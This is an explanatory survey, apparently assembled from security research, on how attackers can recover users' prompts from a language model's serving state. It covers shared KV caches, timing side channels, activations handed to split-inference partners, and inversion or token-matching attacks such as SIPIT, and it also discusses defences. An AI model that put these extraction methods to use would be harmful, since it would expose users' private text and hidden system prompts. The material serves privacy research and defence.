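# Recovering earlier conversation content from a language model's internal state and cache

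## What does a language model keep of a conversation, and who can reach it?

A large language model is a program that continues text. It takes a sequence of tokens, which are words or word fragments, and computes a probability for every possible next token. A chat assistant repeats this computation until its answer is complete. During this process, the machine stores numbers derived from the conversation, including vectors for each token, intermediate results that save computation later, and scores for possible next tokens. Many of these numbers depend so closely on the text that someone who obtains them can learn something about the conversation, and sometimes can reconstruct it word for word.

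This working state is separate from the model's weights, the numbers learned in training that all users share. A chat doesn't change the weights, so a secret that someone types today is in the working state, not in the weights. Models can also repeat passages of their training data, but that is a different problem with its own large literature. *The Illusion of Local Privacy* (Ibrahim, Ikram and Salama, 2026) makes the same distinction, separating research on memorised training examples from its own question of what happens to a prompt after it reaches the serving software. If a company later trains a new model on its chat logs, the text can get into that model's weights, and recovering it becomes a training-data problem.

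### From prompt to first token

*Prompt Inference Attack on Distributed Large Language Model Inference Frameworks* (Luo, Yu and Xiao, 2025) uses the example phrase "It is in the spirit". GPT-2, an early OpenAI model whose weights anyone can download, splits the phrase into five tokens and replaces each with its number in a vocabulary of 50,257: 1026, 318, 287, 262, 4437. A real chat request is longer, because the application puts a system prompt (its own instructions, usually hidden from the user) before the user's words. A lookup table then turns each token number into an embedding, which is a vector of 1,280 numbers in GPT-2 Large. No information has been lost at this point, because anyone with the table and an embedding can look up the token.

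The embeddings now pass through a stack of layers. Each layer puts out one new vector per token position, the activation or hidden state. Inside the layer, a step called attention multiplies the incoming vector at position $i$ by three learned matrices, which gives a query $q_i$, a key $k_i$ and a value $v_i$. It compares the query with the keys of the same position and all earlier ones, and uses the results as weights in an average of the values:

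$$o_i = \sum_{j \le i} a_{ij}\, v_j, \qquad a_{ij} = \frac{\exp(q_i \cdot k_j / \sqrt{d})}{\sum_{t \le i} \exp(q_i \cdot k_t / \sqrt{d})}$$

Here $d$ is the number of entries in a key vector. Roughly, a position's key determines how much that position counts for later tokens, and its value is what it contributes to them. A small feed-forward network then transforms each position separately and passes the output to the next layer.

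After the last layer, only the vector at the final position is used to predict the next token. One more matrix turns it into 50,257 logits, the raw scores for every possible next token. A standard formula converts these into probabilities, and the program picks the first token of the answer, usually by a weighted random draw. Engineers call the work up to this point prefill, and the user experiences it as the time to first token, the delay between sending a request and receiving the first piece of the answer. Yan and Zhang (2026), in *Mirage*, attribute that delay mostly to queueing and prefill. During decoding, which follows, each new token passes through all the layers to produce the next one, until the model produces an end marker or reaches a length limit.

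### What stays, and for how long

As the formula above shows, each new position in decoding has its own query but needs the keys and values of every earlier position. Recomputing them at each step would be very wasteful, so the server stores them in the KV cache. It can discard most other intermediate results immediately. Once the next layer has used an activation, the server reuses that memory. The server also discards queries after use, and logits once the program has picked a token, unless the service returns some of the logits to the customer.

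The cache is far bigger than the text. *From Tensor Buffer to Distributed Memory Hierarchy* (Li, Wang and Chen, 2026) gives its size in bytes as 2 × layers × key-value heads × head dimension × tokens × bytes per number, where the 2 counts keys and values, and heads are parallel copies of the attention step. For a typical model with 70 billion parameters, this gives 2 × 80 × 8 × 128 × 2 bytes, or 320 KiB, per token. The nineteen characters of "It is in the spirit" would take up about 1.6 MiB, and a conversation of 128,000 tokens about 40 GiB. *LLMs in Cloud* (Noor, Rafee and colleagues, 2026) describes the result as a change in kind, in which serving engines that once kept nothing between requests now hold large amounts of state.

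The serving software determines how long the cache lasts. In the simplest design, the server frees it when the request ends. Chat services often keep it between turns, since the next message arrives with the whole history in front of it. Li and colleagues found no system among the roughly three dozen entries in their survey that specifies the terms for keeping the cache, such as how long a session's cache may stay or how the server isolates it from other sessions.

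With prefix caching, the server keeps the cache of a finished request and reuses it for any later request that begins with the same tokens, possibly from someone else. According to *Automatic Prefix Caching*, from the documentation of vLLM, a widely used open-source serving program, the server puts a finished request's memory blocks at the back of a queue of free blocks, where they can be reused until another request needs the space. A quiet server will therefore keep old conversations longer than a busy one. OpenAI states in its documentation that its prompt cache stores key and value tensors, not the tokens themselves, and that entries last from minutes to hours. *Tutti* (2026) and *DUAL-BLADE* (2026) both describe ways of moving the cache from the graphics processor's memory to solid-state drives, so a copy might be found there too.

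Some newer models replace part of the KV cache with a recurrent state, a fixed-size memory that every token updates. Fu, Liu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Privacy Leakage from Recurrent State in LLM Inference* that each entry in this state mixes contributions from many tokens, so an operator can't remove one fact by deleting a single entry. Old content can fade as later tokens overwrite it, but some of it may remain while the service carries the state forward.

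### Why only identical beginnings can share a cache

Luo, Yu and Xiao ran "Look at the dog sitting on the floor" and "Look at the cat sitting on the floor" through GPT-2 and Llama-3.2 and compared the activations after the first layer. The largest difference by far was at the fourth word, the only one that differs between the sentences. The activations at the later words also differed, though by less, because attention had already mixed a little information about "dog" or "cat" into them.

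In the first layer, a token's key and value depend only on the token itself and its position, because attention has not yet mixed in information from other tokens. From the second layer on, they also depend on everything earlier, so the keys and values stored for "sitting on the floor" after "dog" are wrong for the same words after "cat". A server can safely reuse the cache for "Look at the" but has to recompute the rest.

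vLLM enforces the rule with hashes, short fingerprints of data. It divides the cache into blocks and computes each block's hash from the tokens in the block together with the hash of the block before it, so a match on the third block implies a match on the first two. It caches only full blocks. In the documentation's example, with blocks of four tokens, a new request has its first ten tokens in common with an earlier one, and the server finds just two blocks, or eight tokens. Real blocks usually hold 16 to 32 tokens. Operators can also add a cache salt to the first hash, a value that confines sharing to requests carrying the same salt.

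The identical-prefix rule has exceptions. Li and colleagues mention CacheBlend, which fuses separately cached passages when an application pastes retrieved documents into a prompt, and *HijackKV* (2026) examines the risks of such position-independent reuse. Other caches sit in front of the model and return stored answers. *Governing the KV Cache* (2026) distinguishes exact-response caches, which require the whole prompt to match an old one byte for byte, from semantic caches, which require only a similar meaning. An outsider who gets a hit in a semantic cache learns that somebody asked something similar. This is less specific than what a prefix match reveals, but a semantic hit is much easier to trigger.

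### Who can observe what

On ordinary hardware, the machine's operator can read everything, including the plain text, and has nothing to reconstruct. A trusted execution environment is hardware that isolates a computation from the operator. Luo, Shao and colleagues (2025) argue in *Shadow in the Cache* that the operator can get the KV cache even when a service runs its model in such an environment. They say high-throughput services deliberately keep the cache outside the protected area because it is too large to fit and would take too long to encrypt. They assume an attacker who has the cache and the model's weights but cannot observe the short-lived activations inside the graphics processor.

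A partner who computes some of the layers receives a vector for every token position as a normal part of the job. Systems such as Petals split a model across several people's machines so that nobody has to host all of it. The user's computer runs the first few layers and sends the activations to a stranger's computer, which runs the next ones. Politis and Pappas (2026) add in *LLM-Attack Suite* that when the participants also train the model together, gradients travel back over the same link. A gradient describes how a change in the activations would alter the training error, and it also carries information about the text.

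Everyone else has to work from the service's output or from side channels, which leak information through how a computation runs, such as its timing or power use. Another tenant (a customer on the same serving system) can time the answers to its own requests. *Selective KV-Cache Sharing to Mitigate Timing Side-Channels in LLM Inference* (2025) limits this tenant to timing, with no access to other people's prompts, the weights or the contents of the cache. The timing can still reveal a cache hit, because a hit skips part of the prefill and the first token comes sooner.

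An ordinary API user, who sends requests to a model through its programming interface, may want to recover an application's hidden system prompt. The user receives the model's answers and, in some cases, output probabilities. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) found that 23% of the reachable endpoints on OpenRouter, a gateway to many model providers, return some output probabilities on request. Among large providers, O'Reilly's *Don't Blame the Model* reports that Google returns probabilities for the 20 most likely tokens, Anthropic returns none, and OpenAI returns none for its GPT-5 models. Developers in the forum thread *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed* quote the error message that OpenAI's API returns for such requests to its reasoning models.

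An eavesdropper on the network doesn't need an account. Encryption hides the words of a streamed answer but not the size and timing of its packets, which *Whisper Leak* (2025) relies on. *NetEcho* (2025) notes that a packet may hold several tokens, so the eavesdropper has to estimate how many.

The remaining possibility is a program running on the same hardware as the model. *I Know What You Said* (2025) and *Detokenization Leaks* (2026) study a program that runs alongside a local model and monitors the processor's memory cache, a hardware component unrelated to the KV cache. Fu and colleagues use an unprivileged program that reads the power draw of a shared graphics card. Ibrahim and colleagues consider a program under the same user account as the model, such as a browser extension or editor plugin, and look for plain prompt text that the serving software left in memory.

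| Observer | What the observer gets | What stays out of reach | Studied by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operator of the machine | KV cache and weights | Activations inside protected hardware | Luo and colleagues, *Shadow in the Cache* |
| Partner computing some layers | Activations for every token position; gradients during joint training | The text and its token numbers | Luo and colleagues, *Prompt Inference Attack*; Politis and Pappas |
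| Another tenant | Timing of its own answers | Other tenants' prompts, the cache contents, the weights | Yan and Zhang; *Selective KV-Cache Sharing* |
| Ordinary API user | Answers; on some services, probabilities of the likeliest tokens | System prompt, activations, KV cache | *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* |
| Network eavesdropper | Size and timing of encrypted packets | The contents of the packets | *Whisper Leak*; *NetEcho* |
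| Program on the same hardware | Processor-cache timing or power readings; under the same user account, possibly leftover text | Usually the text and the model's tensors | *I Know What You Said*; Fu and colleagues; Ibrahim and colleagues |

Politis and Pappas record separately what signal the attacker observes, what the attacker already knows and how much computation the attack may use. They are right to insist on this, because two attacks on the same activations are hard to compare if one attacker has the user's privately trained layers and the other has only the public version.

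### Three kinds of disclosure

An attacker can use a membership test to check whether someone else has sent a text that the attacker already has. For example, a rival law firm might draft the opening of a contract and check whether it is already in a shared cache. The firm would learn whether the text was there, but it wouldn't recover any new text.

Attribute inference yields a fact about the conversation or the person, such as the topic of a chat or the user's age, which may not appear in the text. Fu and colleagues test for attributes that an author never stated, and count a disclosure only when predictions for new people beat a baseline that ignores the signal. Without that condition, an attacker who always guessed the most common age group would look successful.

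Verbatim reconstruction recovers text that the attacker did not have. Luo, Shao and colleagues aim for it because it exposes exact credentials and personal details, which a paraphrase would not preserve.

The categories can overlap. Yan and Zhang describe attackers who reconstruct text through a series of membership tests, guessing the next token or phrase after a known beginning and checking each guess against the cache. Each test reveals at most a few bits, so the attack is feasible for a form with one blank and a short list of plausible entries, but much harder for free text.

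### How researchers measure success

Exact recovery can be measured as the share of tokens an attack gets right or as the share of documents it recovers in full. An attack that gets 31 tokens of a 32-token message right has a token recovery of 97% and an exact-document recovery of zero. Small differences in token recovery can therefore mean large differences in exact-document recovery. If errors were independent, an attack that gets 94.2% of tokens right would recover about 15% of 32-token documents in full (0.942 to the power of 32), and one that gets 97.4% right would recover about 43%. Politis and Pappas measured 13.7% and 37.8% at those two token rates. They also compare each score with always guessing the most common token, which is right for 2.6% of tokens in their Wikipedia text and 20.3% in their source code. A token recovery of 25% on the source code would therefore be only slightly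 better than this guess.

ROUGE-L measures overlap in wording. It finds the longest series of words that two texts share in the same order, gaps allowed, and compares its length with the length of each text. If the original is "my flight leaves Oslo at nine" and the attacker recovers "the flight leaves Bergen at nine", four of the six words match in order, so the score is 0.67 even though the city is wrong.

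BERTScore measures how close two texts are in meaning. A second language model turns the words of both texts into vectors, and the score reflects how well the vectors match. "The doctor found a tumour" and "a physician discovered cancer" share only one word and get a ROUGE-L of 0.22, but BERTScore rates them as close. BERTScore is therefore suitable for medical secrets, where revealing the gist is harmful, but not for passwords, which an attacker needs exactly. Luo, Shao and colleagues report both scores and treat values below 0.1 as no better than random guessing.

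Membership tests are usually scored by the attacker's advantage, which is the probability that the attacker answers "cached" when the text is in the cache, minus the probability of the same answer when it is not. An attacker who says "cached" for 90 of 100 cached texts and for 15 of 100 uncached ones has an advantage of 0.75. Tossing a coin gives an advantage of zero, and so does always answering "cached". Advantage does not account for how rare cached texts are among the candidates. If this attacker tries 1,000 texts and only one is cached, they will get about 150 false alarms and at most one true hit, so they have to repeat the measurement or start from a shorter list.

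## Can the exact text be recovered from a model's activations?

A partner in a system such as Petals receives one activation for each token position, a list of decimal numbers that is often thousands long and contains no words. Słowikowski and Majewski (2026), in *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States*, observe that people typically treat this as a privacy boundary. A reasonable argument for doing so is that each layer averages over earlier tokens, rescales its vectors and passes them through non-linear functions, and each of these operations can turn different inputs into the same output. If two texts produced the same activations, nobody could tell from those activations which text the user had typed.

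Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Are Injective and Hence Invertible*, proved that in standard models such coincidences have probability zero.

### Why two texts do not share an activation

The theorem covers decoder-only transformers, the type of model in which each position draws only on itself and earlier positions. It assumes a finite vocabulary and a maximum text length. All components of the model must be real-analytic, which roughly means so smooth that a power series reproduces them exactly around every point. The developers must draw the starting weights at random from a continuous distribution, such as a bell curve, and train the model with a finite number of gradient-descent steps (small adjustments that reduce the training error) of size between 0 and 1. Let $r(s;\theta)$ be the final layer's activation at the last token of text $s$, in a model with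 weights $\theta$. Then, with probability one, the weights $\theta_T$ after $T$ training steps satisfy

$$s \neq s' \;\Longrightarrow\; r(s;\theta_T) \neq r(s';\theta_T)$$

for every pair of texts up to the maximum length. Mathematicians call such a map injective. The proof goes as follows.

1. Take two different texts and let $h(\theta) = \lVert r(s;\theta) - r(s';\theta)\rVert^2$, the squared distance between their activations. This function is real-analytic in the weights, because the model is a finite chain of additions, multiplications, exponentials, divisions and smooth activation functions, and a chain of real-analytic functions is real-analytic too.
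2. A real-analytic function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set of measure zero. Such a set has no volume, just as a curve on a sheet of paper has no area. One choice of weights that separates the two texts is enough to rule out "everywhere". If the texts differ in their last token, switch the layers off, so that the last activation is just that token's embedding plus its position. If they differ only earlier, set an attention head to put almost all its weight on the first position where they differ.
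3. There are only finitely many pairs of texts, and finitely many sets without volume still have no volume together. Random starting weights therefore have zero probability of producing a collision, meaning two texts with identical activations.
4. Training might still move the weights into the collision set. But the factor by which a gradient step stretches volume is itself real-analytic and not zero everywhere. Outside a set of measure zero, the step can stretch and bend a region of possible weights but can't flatten it. The weights therefore keep a continuous distribution after every step, and the probability of a collision stays at zero.

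Someone could still build a collision by hand, for example by giving two vocabulary entries the same embedding. A more serious gap is that the proof treats weights as real numbers with infinitely many decimals. In *Transformer Injectivity & Geometric Robustness*, von Strauss (2025) extends the result to every layer and points out that a computer can store only finitely many values for each weight. Common practices such as clipping gradients or updating weights at low precision also fall outside the theorem, he notes. The theorem therefore gives strong reason to expect no collisions in a real model, but this still needs to be tested by measurement.

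### How far apart the activations are

The theorem doesn't give a minimum distance either. Two activations that differ only in the fiftieth decimal place would satisfy the theorem but be identical on any ordinary computer. Nikolaou and colleagues therefore ran 100,000 texts, including Wikipedia articles, web pages and Python code, through six models and compared the last activations of all pairs, about 5 billion per model. They counted activations within $10^{-6}$ of each other as a collision and found none. In Meta's Llama-3.1-8B, the closest pair was 0.001 apart after the first layer, 0.129 in the middle and 0.620 at the end. They then ran a harder test, appending every token in the vocabulary to each of the ten texts with the closest activations. This gave more than 343 billion pairs for Google's small Gemma3-1B, again without a collision.

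Von Strauss found that activations get longer with depth. The distances between different texts' activations grow roughly in proportion, so the larger distances don't show that later layers separate texts better.

He also tested rounding the activations. With 8 bits per number, or 256 levels, he found no collisions in any of the Llama-3 and Qwen models he tested. With 4 bits, or 16 levels, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct had 1,713 colliding pairs, mostly in the deeper layers. His geometrical explanation is that rounding causes no collisions as long as it moves every activation by less than half the distance between the closest pair.

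Nikolaou and colleagues found no collisions after rounding to 4 bits, but they rounded the weights rather than the activations. Rounding the weights produces a slightly different model whose activations still have many decimals, whereas rounding the activations merges nearby ones directly. The 1,713 collisions von Strauss found offer less protection than they seem to, because he used one rounding scale for each whole layer, which a few extreme values can make very coarse, and compared only the last activation of each text. An attacker who has the activations at every position gets many more chances to tell two texts apart.

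### Matching one token at a time

An attacker can't feasibly find the one text that fits by trying every possibility, because a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows $100{,}000^{1{,}000} = 10^{5000}$ texts of 1,000 tokens. Nikolaou and colleagues avoid this search with an algorithm called SIPIT, which relies on each activation depending only on its own token and the tokens before it.

They explain the attack with a vocabulary of three letters, a, b and c, and a user who has typed "a b". The attacker has the model and the activation at each position. The attacker first runs a, b and c through the model separately and finds that only a produces the first activation. The attacker then runs "a a", "a b" and "a c" and finds that only "a b" produces the second activation at the second position. Each position takes at most one check per vocabulary token, so recovering the text of 1,000 tokens with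 a vocabulary of 100,000 takes at most $1{,}000 \times 100{,}000 = 10^8$ checks.

In practice the search is much shorter, because SIPIT uses gradients to choose which candidates to try first. On versions of Mistral-7B and Llama-3.1-8B with 4-bit weights, it tried about 0.2% of the vocabulary per token and recovered all 50 ten-token test prompts. At that rate the 1,000-token text would take around 200,000 checks. On GPT-2 Small, it fully recovered 100 prompts of 20 tokens each, in 28 seconds on average, while the same algorithm without gradients took over an hour. A tenth of these prompts were random strings of tokens, so the attack can't have depended on guessing plausible English.

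SIPIT still finds the right token if the error in the observed activation is less than half the distance between the activations of the two closest candidates.

The attacker needs the activations at every position and the weights of all layers up to the point of observation, to compute what each candidate would produce. According to the theorem, the last activation alone identifies the whole text in principle. But an attacker who has only that activation can't check the first token separately from the rest, and Nikolaou and colleagues left an efficient algorithm for this case to future work. A partner in split inference receives the activations at all positions. A copied KV cache also has an entry for each position, but there the attacker has to match keys and values instead.

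Nikolaou and colleagues conclude that any system that stores or transmits hidden states is handling the user's verbatim text and should meet the data-protection duties that apply to that text. The Hamburg data protection commissioner argued in 2024 that a model's weights are not personal data, but Nikolaou and colleagues reply that this argument concerns training data and doesn't address activations. Their conclusion is convincing for a full set of activations from a known model, but for a single stored vector it is supported only by the theorem, since they have no practical way to recover the text.

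Słowikowski and Majewski studied a method similar to SIPIT. It also works one position at a time, but it first adjusts an artificial embedding until the model's output matches the observed activation, then looks for the nearest real tokens. On ten-token web texts and the last layer of GPT-2 Small, it recovered 66.9% of the texts in full, and 97.5% with a longer search and more candidates per position. SIPIT recovered all 100 texts on which they compared the methods, and was 27 to 47 times faster.

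The slower method is useful mainly for studying failures. An attacker can tell whether a recovery has worked without seeing the original text, because the total mismatch by the end of the text was about ten orders of magnitude larger when a token was wrong. The errors were mostly in common words and punctuation, such as "the", "and" and the comma, whose embeddings lie close together. Names, technical terms and digits were recovered more accurately. However, these are raw error counts, and common tokens also appear most often, so the difference may be smaller than it looks. If the difference is real, the tokens that matter most for privacy are the easiest to recover. The study used one small model, very short texts and known weights, and tested no defences.

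### Why deeper layers do not protect the text

To protect their text, a user might run more of the model's layers on their own machine and send only activations from deep in the model, which hold more abstract features. *Depth Gives a False Sense of Privacy* (Dong, Meng and colleagues, 2025) tested this defence with four attacks on six models of 7 to 70 billion parameters. Two of the attacks assume that the attacker knows the model's weights. The better of these two, tested on 479 short texts with the 32-layer Llama-2-7B, recovered 52.6% of the texts in full from layer 2, 48.2% from layer 8, 31.7% from layer 16, 27.4% from layer 24 and 4.0% from the last layer.

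The attack also recovered most of a 4,112-token medical prompt from the middle layer of Llama-3-8B, with a token F1 score of 86.88 out of 100. F1 combines the share of recovered tokens that are correct with the share of original tokens that the attack recovered. The attack recovered none of the longest prompts perfectly, but the mistakes often didn't hinder the attacker. In one message about a family conflict, for example, it produced "boyfriend" where the user had written "friend".

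Most of the fall from 52.6% to 4.0% probably comes from the difficulty of the search rather than a loss of information. Like Słowikowski and Majewski, Dong and colleagues adjust artificial embeddings until the activations match. With more layers between the embeddings and the activations, the gradients that guide these adjustments become enormous and the search gets stuck. At layer 16, their simpler attack scored an F1 of only 7.6 on a sample of the texts. Their second attack, which keeps the gradients stable by building each embedding from a limited set of basic vectors, scored 69.1 at the same layer.

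Qu, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Prompt Inversion Attack against Collaborative Inference of Large Language Models*, describe a related obstacle. Many artificial embeddings lead to nearly the same deep activation, and most of them correspond to meaningless text. The injectivity theorem doesn't rule this out, because it covers only real tokens, not arbitrary vectors between them. Qu and colleagues therefore keep the search close to real embeddings and then check candidate tokens against the activation. They split Llama-65B among four participants and attacked from the position of the last one, who receives activations after about three quarters of the layers. Their attack recovered 88.4% of the tokens in a set of travel reviews, compared with 22.8% for the best earlier method.

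An attack that doesn't search at all gives the clearest evidence that the information survives. Luo and colleagues, who made the comparison of the "dog" and "cat" sentences, write the activation at position $i$ as

$$e_i = g(t_i) + \epsilon(t_1, \dots, t_{i-1})$$

where $t_i$ is the token at that position, $g$ is its own contribution and $\epsilon$ is a much smaller shift from the tokens before it. Activations of the same token therefore form a cluster, whatever sentence it comes from. In later layers the clusters spread out and seem to overlap in a two-dimensional plot, but the real vectors have far more dimensions (3,072 in Microsoft's Phi-3.5), and a classifier can still separate them. On sentences containing names, dates and other personal details, Luo and colleagues' classifier got 97% of tokens right after Phi-3.5's first layer and 81% after its last.

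Dong and colleagues suspect that the constant width of transformers is part of the reason. Image classifiers typically get narrower with depth, which forces them to discard detail, but a language model's vectors stay the same length from the first layer to the last. The researchers suggest varying the width as a possible defence.

### What a partner in split inference can recover

In the simplest form of split inference, a phone or laptop runs the first few layers and a company's server runs the rest. In *What Does the Server See?*, Fan, Wang and colleagues (2026) put five layers on the user's device and tested whether a server with access to all the weights could recover the prompt. They tested ten models from the Qwen3 and Falcon3 families, with up to 30 billion parameters, on general questions and patients' messages to doctors. Their attack adjusts the artificial embeddings of the whole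 text at once and converts them to tokens at the end. Precision (the share of recovered tokens that are right) and recall (the share of original tokens recovered) were above 98% in most cases. The smallest Falcon3 model had the lowest recall, about 92%.

They also compared five attacks on Qwen3-8B, using general questions that averaged about 36 tokens. Each score is the average of precision and recall.

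| Attack | Needs the weights | Tokens recovered | Minutes per text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Luo and colleagues, trained classifier | No | 43.1% | 0.22, without training |
| Dong and colleagues | Yes | 88.3% | 7.43 |
| Qu and colleagues | Yes | 98.5% | 9.59 |
| Fan and colleagues | Yes | 99.5% | 7.20 |
| Nikolaou and colleagues, SIPIT | Yes | 99.7% | 4.92, on texts cut to a tenth of their length |

On the shortened texts, Fan and colleagues' attack took 0.78 minutes and was as accurate as SIPIT. They argue that the speed advantage grows with length, because SIPIT has to process a longer prefix for each new token. The classifier's 43.1% is far below the results that Luo and colleagues reported for it. The training data may explain the gap, since a classifier can't recognise tokens that weren't in it.

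Running more layers on the user's device takes more computation and protects the prompt only a little. Fan and colleagues tested this on the smallest Qwen3 model. They also set half of each activation's entries to zero, because the attack was otherwise too strong for differences to show. On the general questions, the attack's precision fell from 99.8% with two layers on the device to 92.9% with five and 77.7% with seven, which still leaves the prompt mostly readable.

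### When the attacker does not know the weights

SIPIT and the other matching attacks must compute the activations each candidate would produce, so they don't work when the weights are secret. *Privacy-Aware Split Inference with Speculative Decoding for Large Language Models* (2026) describes a system that keeps the first layers on the user's machine, and notes that SIPIT needs those layers. But an attacker can instead learn from examples how activations correspond to tokens. The system's developers trained a simple decoder on fewer than 1,100 activation-token pairs, and it recovered about 59% of tokens when two layers were on the user's machine. Results varied by about 10 points between runs, and the developers expect more training data to improve recovery.

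Such examples are easy to get in an open network like Petals. The same person can host some layers and also submit prompts as a user, and then knows both the text and the activations that arrive. Luo and colleagues tested three attackers of this kind:

- An attacker with unlimited queries and example texts similar to the victim's got over 90% of tokens right at all the layers they tested.
- An attacker whose examples came from a different source did much worse at first. On GPT-2, a classifier trained on Wikipedia got 98% of tokens right in other Wikipedia text but 61% in a collection of questions, about a quarter of whose tokens were missing from the training data. Artificial sequences containing the missing tokens mostly closed the gap, at about 30 times the query cost.
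- An attacker with no example texts and very few queries got more than half of the tokens in early layers but largely failed in later ones.

So depth does offer some protection when the attacker knows neither the weights nor the kind of text and can't send many queries.

An attacker may also know the weights approximately, since many private models are adapted from public ones. Qu and colleagues attacked public models to which a user had added small private adapters (extra weights from fine-tuning). By estimating the adapters and the text together, they still recovered 85.4% of tokens from Guanaco-65B, a fine-tuned version of Llama. Dong and colleagues had less success with full derivatives of Llama-3. They could identify the public ancestor almost perfectly from the activations, but when they used a copy of it to attack the derivatives, F1 on mental-health questions was at most 43 for a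 medical version and 31 for the later Llama-3.1.

Their other attack without weights did better. It uses only examples to train a translation model that turns activations into text. On Llama-3.1, it recovered 61% of short instructions in full when they came from the same collection as the training data, but only 13% of longer ones from another collection. After training on general instructions, it could reconstruct long mental-health questions fairly well, but not programming tasks. One attacker Dong and colleagues consider is a third-party safety auditor who reads a model's activations to detect false statements. The auditor would therefore learn most from conversations similar to text they already have.

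### Why adding noise is a poor defence

A user's device could add random noise to the activations before sending them, but the server's layers need the same information as the attacker. To hide a token from SIPIT, the noise has to move its activation at least half the distance to some other token's activation, and noise that large may well make the server answer a different question. Fan and colleagues observed this problem on the smallest Qwen3 model. Their attack kept a precision of 94.5% on the general questions under fairly strong noise. With ten times as much noise, precision fell to 3.6%, but the model's answers also deteriorated badly. For example, when asked why some people enjoy horror films, the model answered with the expected profit of an investment.

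Dong and colleagues found the same pattern when they added noise to the input embeddings. Noise that lowered the model's score on a general-knowledge test to below 40% barely affected their trained translator.

Noise in carefully chosen directions works better. Fan and colleagues calculate changes that disturb the reconstruction as much as possible and the server's output as little as possible. With these changes, their attack on the horror-film question recovered mostly gibberish, and the model still gave a sensible answer. Noorbakhsh, Khalili and Schatbakhsh (2026) instead train the shared representation to carry as little information about the prompt as the task allows. In *Defense Against Prompt Inversion Attacks*, they report up to 35% less attack success than with existing defences. If an attack recovers nearly every token, cutting its success by about a third would still leave much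 of the prompt readable. Scrambling or encrypting the activations avoids the trade-off between privacy and output quality in principle, because someone with the right key can undo the change exactly.

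## What can be read from a copied KV cache?

The server soon overwrites activations, so an attacker has to take part in the computation to collect them. The KV cache lasts longer and often moves between machines, so someone who gets a copy an hour after the conversation can still analyze it.

### Why caches leave the graphics processor

Graphics processors don't have enough memory to keep every cache. The 40 GiB cache in Li and colleagues' example of a long conversation would fill about half of an Nvidia A100's 80 GB, which must also hold the model's weights. When the memory is full, the server can delete an old cache and recompute it if the conversation resumes, or move it to cheaper storage. *LMCache* (2025) describes software for moving caches and includes usage data that some operators agreed to share. Over five weeks, the portion of the cache that no longer fit on these operators' graphics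 processors grew significantly.

*Tiered KV Cache Offloading in vLLM* (Ozeri, Harnik and colleagues, 2026) describes how vLLM now copies the KV cache to the machine's ordinary memory, and from there to files, cloud storage or other machines. When ordinary memory fills up, the server deletes the oldest pieces there, but the copies in storage remain. Servers that use the same storage folder automatically share its contents. In a benchmark with long conversations, the graphics processors could hold about 64 conversations and ordinary memory about 128. With more conversations than that, adding disk storage more than doubled throughput, so operators have a strong financial reason to use it.

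Commercial services do something similar. Microsoft's *Prompt caching* states that Azure normally deletes an OpenAI model's in-memory cache within an hour of its last use. An extended option keeps the cache for up to 24 hours by moving keys and values to storage near the graphics processor.

Caches also cross the network because many services run prefill and decoding on separate machines. *An Optical KV Cache Network for Disaggregated LLM Serving* (2026) explains that prefill needs mostly computing power and decoding needs mostly memory, so each runs best on its own group of processors. Some systems, including DeepSeek's, resend the full cache at every turn of a conversation to whichever decoding machine has capacity.

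vLLM's *Security* page warns that all communication between machines, including cache transfers, is insecure by default and that operators must put the machines on an isolated network. A flaw in versions 0.6.5 to 0.8.4 made isolation harder. According to OSV's *CVE-2025-47277*, an entry in a public database of software flaws, one cache-transfer component was meant to use a private network address but accepted connections on all of the machine's addresses. An attacker might have been able to run their own code on the server. But Red Hat's *CVE-2025-47277* page notes that the attacker would have needed direct network access to a badly configured system, and that few operators used the component.

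### Why the operator is the adversary

*Shadow in the Cache* (Luo, Shao and colleagues, NDSS security conference, February 2026) assumes that the attacker is the company running the service. It focuses on confidential services, where the customer encrypts the prompt and only a trusted execution environment can decrypt it. If the service stores the cache outside this protected hardware, the operator has access to it without breaking into anything.

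The operator usually has the weights as well. A company that runs its own closed model owns them. If the service uses an open model, anyone who identifies it can download the weights, and the licence may require the company to disclose which model it uses. Luo, Shao and colleagues add that an attacker can identify a model from its behaviour.

The argument depends on confidential services leaving the cache unprotected, and the paper doesn't survey how many do. The attacks would work equally well for an intruder who copied the cache from a storage pool and had the right model weights.

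### Undoing the projection

The first attack, inversion, reverses the calculation that produced the keys and values. Each layer multiplies the incoming vector $x_i$ by learned matrices. Most current models also rotate the key by an angle that depends on the token's position, written here as a matrix $R_i$:

$$k_i = x_i W_k^\top R_i, \qquad v_i = x_i W_v^\top$$

An attacker who has the weights knows all the matrices and can solve for the incoming vector from either the key or the value:

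$$x_i = k_i R_i^{-1} (W_k^\top)^{-1} = v_i (W_v^\top)^{-1}$$

In the first layer, $x_i$ is the token's embedding apart from some rescaling, so the attacker can look up the token in the model's public embedding table.

This requires $W_k$ or $W_v$ to have an inverse, and in most recent models neither does. The original LLaMA-7B turns a vector of 4,096 numbers into a key of 4,096 numbers, which is reversible. Newer models use grouped-query attention, in which several queries share one key and one value to keep the cache small. Llama-3.1-8B turns a vector of the same size into a key of 1,024 numbers and a value of 1,024. These 2,048 numbers can't determine 4,096 unknowns, so infinitely many vectors fit the same cache entry.

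Inversion nevertheless worked almost perfectly on the first layer of Llama-3.2-1B, which also uses grouped-query attention. Luo, Shao and colleagues attribute this to the high rank of its matrices (roughly, how many independent numbers remain after the multiplication) relative to the length of its vectors. That explanation is doubtful, because inversion failed on two models that keep at least as large a share of the numbers. The 1B model reduces 2,048 numbers to 512, the 8B model has the same ratio, and the 3B model keeps a larger share.

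Text is also harder to recover from deeper layers, where the incoming vector is an activation that already mixes in earlier tokens, so the attacker can't look it up in the embedding table. On LLaMA-7B, the ROUGE-L score for overlap in wording fell from 1.00 in the first layer to 0.04 in the middle one. An attacker could train another model to turn the recovered activations into text, but Luo, Shao and colleagues expect this to require more resources and be less accurate.

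### Comparing the cache with a local copy

The collision attack avoids inverting anything. The attacker runs candidate tokens through their own copy of the model and picks the one whose cache entry is closest to the stolen one:

$$t_i^* = \arg\min_{t}\; \bigl\lVert K_{\text{stolen}}^{(i)} - K_{\text{local}}^{(i)}(t \mid t_1, \dots, t_{i-1}) \bigr\rVert$$

This is the same token-by-token matching that SIPIT performs on activations. Grouped-query attention doesn't prevent it, because the attacker only has to tell the tokens in the vocabulary apart. A thousand numbers are too few to determine an arbitrary vector of 4,096 numbers, but more than enough to distinguish about 128,000 known candidates. The attack needs the cache of only one layer, which can be any layer.

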